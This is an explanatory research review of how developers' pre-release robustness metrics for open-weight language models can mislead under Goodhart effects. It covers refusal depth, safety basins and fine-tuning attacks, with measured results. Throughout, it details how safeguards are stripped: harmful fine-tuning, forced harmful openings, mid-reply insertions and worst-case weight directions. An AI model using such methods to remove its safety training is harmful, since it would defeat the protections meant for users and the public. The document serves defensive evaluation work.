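# Goodhart effects when developers optimize pre-release safety robustness metrics

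## What do pre-release robustness metrics measure, and how can optimizing one spoil it?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model that anyone can download and change by altering its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before release, but afterward they can't control how other people run, alter and share their own copies. Researchers have therefore proposed robustness metrics, which are scores that a developer computes before release to predict how well the safety training will survive such changes. If developers train, tune or select models to raise the score, it can rise while the safety training becomes hardly any more difficult to remove. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

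### Why safety training comes off so easily

Developers teach refusal mostly by showing the model examples of good answers or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Both methods work by changing the model's parameters, also called weights. A company that runs its own model can add filters and watch for misuse, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that these outer protections are useless once the weights are public. The only protection left is the safeguard, meaning a safety property trained into the weights. The paper calls a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual.

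The commonest modification is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. If $\theta$ stands for the released weights, fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the desired answers more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_i \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Nothing in this formula protects refusals, so they survive only if fitting the new data happens to leave them intact. Both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can remove a model's refusals. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which takes far less memory and computing power.

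Fine-tuning can also remove safety training quickly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on harmful examples, and six weight updates raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 1.5% to 87.9%. They argue that this happens because safety training mainly alters the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. When they forced a Llama-2 model without safety training to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. If safe and unsafe models differ mostly in how they begin an answer, an attacker has little to undo. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including that safety depends on a sparse set of weights and that models tend to revert toward their much larger pre-training.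 More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would lead a developer to measure something different.

A safety score for the released model is therefore weak evidence about its many modified copies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that pre-release evaluation covers one specific model, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them. The safety documentation template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models.

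### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines "tampering" as any change to a model's weights or internal activations that can undermine its safeguards. It distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, which is a side effect of adapting a model to some harmless purpose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had earlier measured both kinds in a Llama-2 chat model. As released, the model gave answers of the most harmful grade to 0.3% of the test requests. That share rose to 16.1% after one pass over an ordinary instruction-following dataset, and to about 80% after training on a small set of harmful examples.

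Benign fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made several models less safe but made one, UltraMedical, consistently safer. A hospital that adapts a model is not trying to change how it refuses requests, so the model may become safer by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that they are deploying a less safe model.

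For accidents, a robustness metric has to estimate an average over what ordinary users do, but for attacks it has to estimate the worst case, because attackers look for weaknesses deliberately, need only one success, and can share the resulting model. A defense may improve the average without improving the worst case. Hossain and colleagues compared an undefended Llama-3 model with a version hardened with CRL, a method that reshapes the model's internal representations, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. After benign fine-tuning, the hardened model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

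### The metrics and the later tests

Proposed robustness metrics fall into three families.

- **Depth of refusal** is how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends, for instance whether the model can still turn back to a refusal after a harmful opening.
- **Width of the stable region** is how far someone can move the weights in random directions before refusals fail; the best-known score of this kind is VISAGE, which *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) defines as the average safety margin over such random changes.
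- **Resistance to a fixed set of attacks** is how harmful the model becomes when the developer runs chosen fine-tuning attacks on it before release.

The papers that introduced two much-discussed defenses report results of the third kind. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise.

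To check whether such a score predicted anything, researchers attack the model afterwards and measure what comes out. Four tests recur.

| Test | What it measures | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests that the model fulfills under an attack | 0% to 100%; lower is safer |
| StrongREJECT | How compliant, specific and convincing the answers to harmful requests are | 0 to 1; lower is safer |
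| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge | 25% is chance; a defender wants a score near it |
| MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning | Higher means a more capable model |

The last row is included because an attacker gains little from an attack that wrecks the model. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of lost capability, full fine-tuning made one Qwen model look very harmful but left it able to do very little, cutting its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only attacks that reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value. Even under that restriction, for each of the 21 models they tested, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score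 above 0.74.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is durability and the proxy is the robustness metric.

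A toy case with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that

score = true durability + resistance specific to the test.

A hypothetical model has 10 points of durability and 5 of test-specific resistance, for a score of 15. Training it to score higher adds 2 points of durability and 40 of test-specific resistance, which raises the score to 57. The training didn't favor durability, because a point of either kind raises the score equally and test-specific points were easier to gain. Someone who saw only the score would think the model had improved by 42 points, 21 times its gain in durability. A rival model with 20 points of durability and 5 of test-specific resistance would score only 25 and lose the comparison, even though it would be harder to break with a different attack method. Durability did rise in this example, but the developer can no longer infer it from the score.

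A developer can optimize a metric in three ways. The most direct is to train on it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning and found each one built around a limited model of the attacker. One group of defenses trains the model to stay safe under the worst change within a bounded set:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

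Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is safe and useful, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and $L_c$, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves general ability. When the changes are to the weights, training on this objective is close to optimizing a stable-region metric. Other methods simulate a short attack during training and penalize the model for the outcome, which is close to optimizing a fixed-attack metric.

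The second way to spoil a metric is to tune or patch the defense until it passes. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of existing defenses against a deliberately weakened attack, to see whether this could find better defenses. For Booster, a defense that penalizes the progress of a simulated harmful update, tuning lowered a Qwen model's StrongREJECT score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned configuration ended below 0.82. Part of that gap reflects the stronger attack, so the experiment does not prove that tuning spoiled the measure. It does show that a defense can score very well on the test it was tuned for and still do badly against a stronger attack.

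The third way to spoil a metric is to run many tests, or the same test many times, and choose which result to report. A developer can do this without changing any model.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because scores are noisy, so picking the highest one also favors lucky errors. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that best resisted the test attack, part of its lead is due to chance, and the lead will probably shrink if the test is repeated. The noise in this field can be considerable. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this variant of Goodhart cannot be avoided, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest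 to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the winner's result.

*Extremal* Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary models fails at extreme values of the metric. Suppose that, among models trained in the usual ways, those with wider stable regions lose their refusals more slowly under fine-tuning. A developer who then trains for width may produce a region far wider than any in the original comparison, and nobody has checked whether the relationship holds at that width.

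In the *causal* variant, the developer raises the metric without advancing the goal. Thorough safety training might make refusals both deeper and more durable, so that the two go together. Training a model specifically to recover from harmful openings adds depth without the thoroughness that used to come with it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests are likely to agree less than before.

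*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims, and open weights give such a party access to the model. The defender commits to a defense before release, as Zloczower and colleagues stress, and the attacker then studies the released weights and decides how long to train. An attacker who knows which attacks the metric covered can use a different one. This case fits the original category a little loosely, since the attacker exploits the gap between metric and goal without needing to manipulate the metric.

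These labels are easy to apply after a defense has failed. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat the four categories as candidates that each require evidence of the mechanism, not just a symptom. A high score followed by a successful attack fits all four categories, but it also fits a test that was too weak from the start, with no optimization involved.

### Why the tails of the error matter

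How bad the divergence gets depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation as the toy case, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. The paper examines what happens to $G$ among candidates with ever higher $M$, and most of its results assume that $\xi$ is independent of $G$.

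If the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal both follow normal distributions, very large errors are extremely rare. The correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates then weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, huge errors are uncommon but not extremely rare, so an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal first rises, then falls back to where it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when over-optimizing is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, choosing more strictly than the top 49% can already backfire, and that choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation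 of 0.99995.

Independence between the goal and the discrepancy is a doubtful assumption here, because work on beating one test attack may reduce protection against others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the discrepancy, the result stays benign, meaning that the measure becomes less informative but the goal still grows. The paper also constructs a thick-tailed case in which large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises.

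These theorems cannot precisely forecast how durability scores will behave. They describe selection from a population, which is closer to picking the best of many models than to training one, and they concern limits that a score capped at 1 or 100% cannot reach. Applying them also requires knowing how the error is distributed, which a developer could learn only by measuring durability separately. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI as a whole, nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance. That seems right for a robustness metric as long as the developer has no evidence beyond the score. Testing with attacks that were not used in training, tuning or selection can at least reveal that the model has passed that point.

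## Does training refusals to run deeper make them last?

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which Qi and colleagues call "shallow safety alignment". A model that can also refuse later in the reply should therefore be harder to break. Training models to do this does make them much harder to trick through the prompt or by forcing how the reply begins, and it seems to reduce accidental loss of safety. It protects far less against someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples.

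### How researchers measure depth

To measure depth, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, meaning the same models before safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and had both models predict each answer token by token. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

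Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token. A divergence of zero means the two models give the next token the same probabilities. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterward. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

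Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at refusing after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. When developers instead reward the model's own replies, those replies nearly always open with a refusal, so developers seldom have a harmful opening to penalize. Llama-2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

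A second way to measure depth is to force the model to begin its response with part of a harmful answer and see whether it returns to refusing. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. As Qi and colleagues lengthened the forced opening, the rate of harmful answers from the chat models they tested rose from near zero to over 50%.

The forced-opening test is probably the better measure, because the divergence reflects any change in wording, whether or not it makes the answer safer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for tokens that were still more probable under the base model than under the aligned model, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A developer could therefore raise the divergence late in a reply just by changing the model's style.

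### Training on replies that go wrong and recover

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried uses examples with three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal from there:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

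Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the example reads strangely because a set of instructions breaks off in the middle and turns into "I cannot fulfill your request". The second term trains the model on harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, so that its general behavior stays the same. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

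Meta had not published its safety training pipeline, so Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished Llama-2 chat model. The divergence at later positions rose, as they intended. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives attack success rates for the original and the recovery-trained model.

| Route | Attack or change | Original | Recovery-trained |
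|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or generation | Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prompt or generation | Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompt or generation | Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Prompt or generation | Many different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Examples of a fully obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
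| Malicious fine-tuning | Examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Math problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training worked best against forced openings, the attack most like the training itself. All three malicious fine-tuning attacks still got harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Those attacks came from the 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which predates recovery training, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

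The gains also depend on the fine-tuning setup. When Qi and colleagues began fine-tuning more gently, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded slightly more often on the recovery-trained model (83.6%) than on the original (80.5%). The gentle start also cut the original model's loss of safety on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, nearly as much as recovery training had. A durability result from one fine-tuning setup may therefore be weak evidence about another.

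### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The second remedy leaves the released model alone and changes the loss that the fine-tuner uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss keeps predictions at position $t$ close to those of the aligned model. In effect, the loss multiplies the ordinary update for each token by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as probable. With $\beta_t = 2$, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.02, so training barely raises the token's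 probability further. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth token, the weight is still about 0.89.

With this loss, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The model still learned harmless tasks, though its math accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Two variants support the idea that the first tokens matter most. The attack succeeded 86.2% of the time with a weak constraint at every position and 0.5% of the time with a strong one, but the strong constraint left math accuracy at 2.1%. Combining the constraint with recovery training did not consistently improve results further.

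The protective loss works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose it, and Qi and colleagues proposed it with such services in mind. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead, so the protective loss can help an open-weight model's refusals last only when a well-meaning developer chooses to use it.

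Later work has refined the method without removing this condition. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), which protects particular tokens wherever they occur in the reply. It finds these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model on replies to harmful requests and selecting the 50 whose probability increased most with safety training. They include "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more probable in a base Qwen model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%.

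During fine-tuning, PACT minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}^{\text{safety}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second term grows as the model's probabilities for the protected tokens drift from those of the aligned model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Harmful text in the training data can weaken the aligned model's own tendency to refuse, which would make it a poor reference. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the aligned model makes without seeing the user's request.

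Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on math problems mixed with a minority of harmful examples, then tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 94.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 80.0% with the older first-token constraint, and 29.5% with PACT. Math accuracy was 56% with the older constraint and 81% with PACT. On a Llama-3.1 model, attacks succeeded 78.5% of the time with the older constraint and never with PACT.

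This comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, so it isn't neutral, but the gap from the original 4.6% is very large. PACT's gains also come less from its central idea than the paper's title suggests. On a news-classification task, restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the HarmBench rate only from 73% to 69%. Weighting the tokens by importance brought it to 51.5%, and adding the second reference brought it to 10.5%.

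### Why safety training stays shallow

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it, and it tends to continue whatever it has begun. They say that a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text and any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

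$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

After enough tokens of a reply, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model assigns a probability close to 1 to each next token.

When a token's probability is close to 1, small changes to the weights barely alter it. Lyu and colleagues show that this sensitivity is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its weights. The later tokens of a refusal therefore contribute almost nothing to safety training, and the first update mainly changes the predictions for early tokens. Because that update leaves the later predictions nearly as they were, the same reasoning applies to the next one. By the theorem, later predictions stay close to those of the base model over a fixed number of sufficiently small updates. This holds both for training on example refusals and for direct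 preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose after the first few positions but reached only about 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound becomes $C$, which holds for any model whose raw scores respond to its weights no more strongly than $C$, so it no longer explains anything about late tokens. The researchers present the measurements as a softer version of the assumption, which seems fair, but the theorem describes an idealized model.

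Bach and colleagues instead propose that the training signal weakens along the reply because early tokens influence everything after them, while later ones contribute only their own terms to the loss. The success of recovery training fits Lyu and colleagues' account slightly better. A base model assigns a low probability to a refusal after a harmful opening, so on their account such an example should give a strong signal even late in a reply.

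Their theory also predicts that if a model tends to continue harmful text wherever it appears, recovery training on harmful openings should help less when the harmful text comes later. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. On a recovery-trained Llama-2 model, forced 25-token openings succeeded 3.8% of the time and 25-token insertions succeeded 18.4% of the time. At 100 tokens, the rates were 20.9% and 34.3%. Training against the most damaging insertions lowered the insertion rates to 2.7% and 5.9%, but it did no better against forced openings. Each kind of training worked best against the kind of attack used in it, and Lyu and colleagues call depth alone an incomplete objective.

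### Why depth need not mean durability

The depth score measures what the released weights $\theta$ produce, while durability depends on what the model does at $\theta + \Delta\theta$, after someone has changed them. Two models can therefore have the same depth score but different durability. For example, two tiny models might each compute their tendency to refuse by multiplying two weights, which are 1 and 1 in the first model and 10 and 0.1 in the second. Both produce 1, so no test of their original outputs could distinguish them. But if someone lowers the second weight by 0.1 in each, the first model produces 0.9 and the second produces 0.

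In real models, the same weights compute every token of a reply, so a refusal at the fiftieth token isn't stored anywhere harder for fine-tuning to reach than a refusal at the first. Fine-tuning that changes how the model begins its answers can also change whether it recovers from a bad beginning.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples could raise attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In one fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing was still present, but the signal for complying had become stronger. They trace the failure to the last layers, where a measure of how sharply refusals depend on the weights rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Forcing the damaged model to start with a refusal phrase halved its rate of harmful answers, so the model still had much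 of what it needed to refuse.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives conditions under which fine-tuning must degrade safety. Under these conditions, the weights' drift in directions that affect safety grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that drift, and therefore with the fourth power of training time. Whether a given model meets the conditions is an empirical question. They concern the curvature around the weights, which a developer can't infer from how many tokens deep a refusal goes.

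### The case for depth against accidents

The case that depth protects refusals is stronger for accidental loss, partly because there is a plausible mechanism. Chat models learn to open their answers to harmless requests with stock phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task datasets often go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such data produces especially large updates for the first few tokens, and suggest that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

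Ten updates on database queries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 14.9%. A fourth-power law would suggest a slow start, but it describes a loss, not an attack success rate. If harmless fine-tuning mainly weakens refusal at the start of a response, a model that can refuse a few tokens later may still do so.

An independent test supports this. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on a harmless instruction dataset. Afterward, the original model gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for one with recovery training. They also tested their own method for deepening refusals on four models, which allows a rough comparison between gains in depth and durability. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers without and with their method.

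| Model | After a forced harmful opening | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

Both rates fell in every model. Llama-2 had the largest proportional gains in both depth and durability, and Qwen-2.5 had the smallest. This pattern is consistent with the depth score predicting durability, but four models are too few to establish a relationship. In all four, the forced-opening result improved proportionally more than the fine-tuning result, so the depth score would have overstated the gain in durability.

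A second independent test is much less encouraging. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) reports that a recovery-trained Gemma-2 model refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. A brief round of harmless instruction tuning cut the refusal rate to 10%.

The two results are compatible, because Bach and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model harmful questions directly, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether its refusals still ran deep. A recovery-trained model may keep refusing direct requests after harmless fine-tuning even though it has lost most of its ability to recover from a bad start. The ability that protects it from one round of fine-tuning may then be missing in the next. This matters for open-weight models because people often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned.

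Zhang and colleagues also found limits before any fine-tuning. With a 500-token opening, far beyond the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues' recipe covers, the recovery-trained Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the request set, while the original model refused almost none.

The evidence is mixed on whether depth training increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues write that it does so substantially, often to double-digit rates, and they report such an increase for Llama-2. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, their recovery-trained Gemma model refused 12.8% of requests, compared with 14.0% for the original. A developer considering recovery training would have to measure over-refusal on their own model.

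## Does widening the stable region around a model's weights make its safety last?

Unlike depth scores, stable-region metrics measure how a model behaves when its weights change. Researchers change the weights at random and count how many requests the model still refuses. Several defenses are designed to widen the region in which it keeps refusing. A wider region probably helps against some accidental damage. The evidence that it stops deliberate attacks is much weaker, because harmful fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random.

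### The safety basin and its score

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, researchers moved the weights of chat models along random directions and measured how the attack success rate changed. The models refused about as reliably as before up to a certain distance, beyond which refusals collapsed almost at once. They called the safe area a "safety basin" and found one in all four models they examined. They also found it with other test sets and other ways of judging harm.

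Their VISAGE score summarizes the basin in one number. Along a single random direction $\hat d$, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[S_{\max} - S(\theta + \alpha \hat d)\big], \quad S < S_{\max}$$

Here $S$ is the attack success rate and $S_{\max}$ is 100. The direction is scaled so that $\alpha = 0.5$ changes each layer by half its size, and beyond that point the models were completely broken. The researchers tested about 20 points along each direction with 80 harmful requests, and a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain keywords. They averaged the results over three random directions, which came close to the average over eight.

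Read literally, the condition $S < S_{\max}$ drops every point at which all refusals have failed. A model that was perfectly safe up to $\alpha = 0.1$ and then failed completely would therefore score 100, and so would a model that was safe up to $\alpha = 0.4$. The researchers describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a separate measure of width to future work. However, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats a higher score as a sign of a larger basin.

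The keyword check can also count refusals that didn't happen. When the researchers gave Llama-2's base model the chat model's prompt format, it responded to some harmful requests by repeating its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and the check counted the repeated words as refusals. This error was easy to spot because a base model has no safety training, but it would be harder to spot in a chat model with scrambled weights, which people expect to refuse sometimes.

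### What four models can establish

Llama-3 ranked first on VISAGE, followed by Llama-2, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5. The researchers used each model's default system prompt, except for Llama-3, which has none, so they gave it Llama-2's. They also computed scores with other prompts, and the order of Mistral and Vicuna depends on the prompt.

| Model | Default prompt | No system prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
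|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | none | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Vicuna scores higher than Mistral when all the models use the same system prompt, and also when they use none. An older Mistral model scored 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama-2's system prompt. A developer could therefore greatly raise the score by rewriting the prompt without changing the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can delete the prompt.

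To check whether VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning, the researchers trained only two of the four models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, on harmful examples. Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, remained slightly safer. Attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 89.2% on Vicuna after training on the smallest harmful dataset, and 95.4% and 96.7% after training on the largest.

The researchers fine-tuned only two of the four models, so a meaningless score would get their order right half the time. Even with all four, it would produce a perfect ranking once in 24 tries. The models also differ in their makers, training data and initial safety, any of which could explain the result. The model with the wider basin still lost nearly all its refusals, so even a correct ranking would have done little to help a developer decide whether Llama-2 was safe to release.

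### Why random changes miss the attack

In a space with very many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, its average size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For a model with 7 billion weights, this is about 0.00001. A random change therefore barely moves the model in the direction that harmful training takes.

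*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the radius of the basin at about 251 for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. A harmful fine-tuning run moved the weights by only 0.071. A random change that reaches the edge of the basin typically moves the model about $251 \times 0.0000095 \approx 0.0024$ along the direction of that run. The random change is therefore some 3,500 times longer than the fine-tuning change, but moves the model only about a thirtieth as far in the harmful direction.

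Testing more random directions barely helps. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* used 100, which makes the average more precise, but in a model of this size, 100 random directions together typically capture only about 0.01% of the length of any given direction. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* notes that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning, so it plots that path using the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, but VISAGE still relies on random directions.

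Random changes do contain a little of every dangerous direction, so they aren't completely uninformative. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ of length $r$ raises a model's safety loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Then

$$\text{average damage} = \frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n}, \qquad \text{worst damage} = \frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

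The average damage depends on the total curvature, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, divided by the number of dimensions, $n$, but an attacker can use the sharpest direction, whose curvature is $\lambda_{\max}$. If one direction held half the total curvature of a model with 7 billion weights, the worst damage would be 3.5 billion times the average.

Refusals seem to depend on few directions. Guo and colleagues examined the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of a model's weights before safety-training it. The most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Safety training then made the model about a hundred times less sensitive across most layers. Harmless fine-tuning sharpened the last layers again, so later training can change the flatness a developer measures before release.

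Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in which to change the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, repeatedly adjusting the direction to do more damage. Each model's performance collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. But they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen's safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. This is reassuring about random changes to the weights, but an attacker needs to find only one direction that does damage.

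Chen and colleagues also plotted what happens along the directions that real fine-tuning takes. An official Qwen update for handling longer texts behaved much like a random direction, and the model stayed safe within the basin. Training on a harmless instruction dataset gave a narrower and sharper basin. Along the direction of harmful training, refusals collapsed quickly, but the model kept its math, coding and general knowledge. The researchers call this direction nearly worst-case, which is accurate for safety but not for the model as a whole. The true worst direction ruined every ability, leaving a model useless to an attacker.

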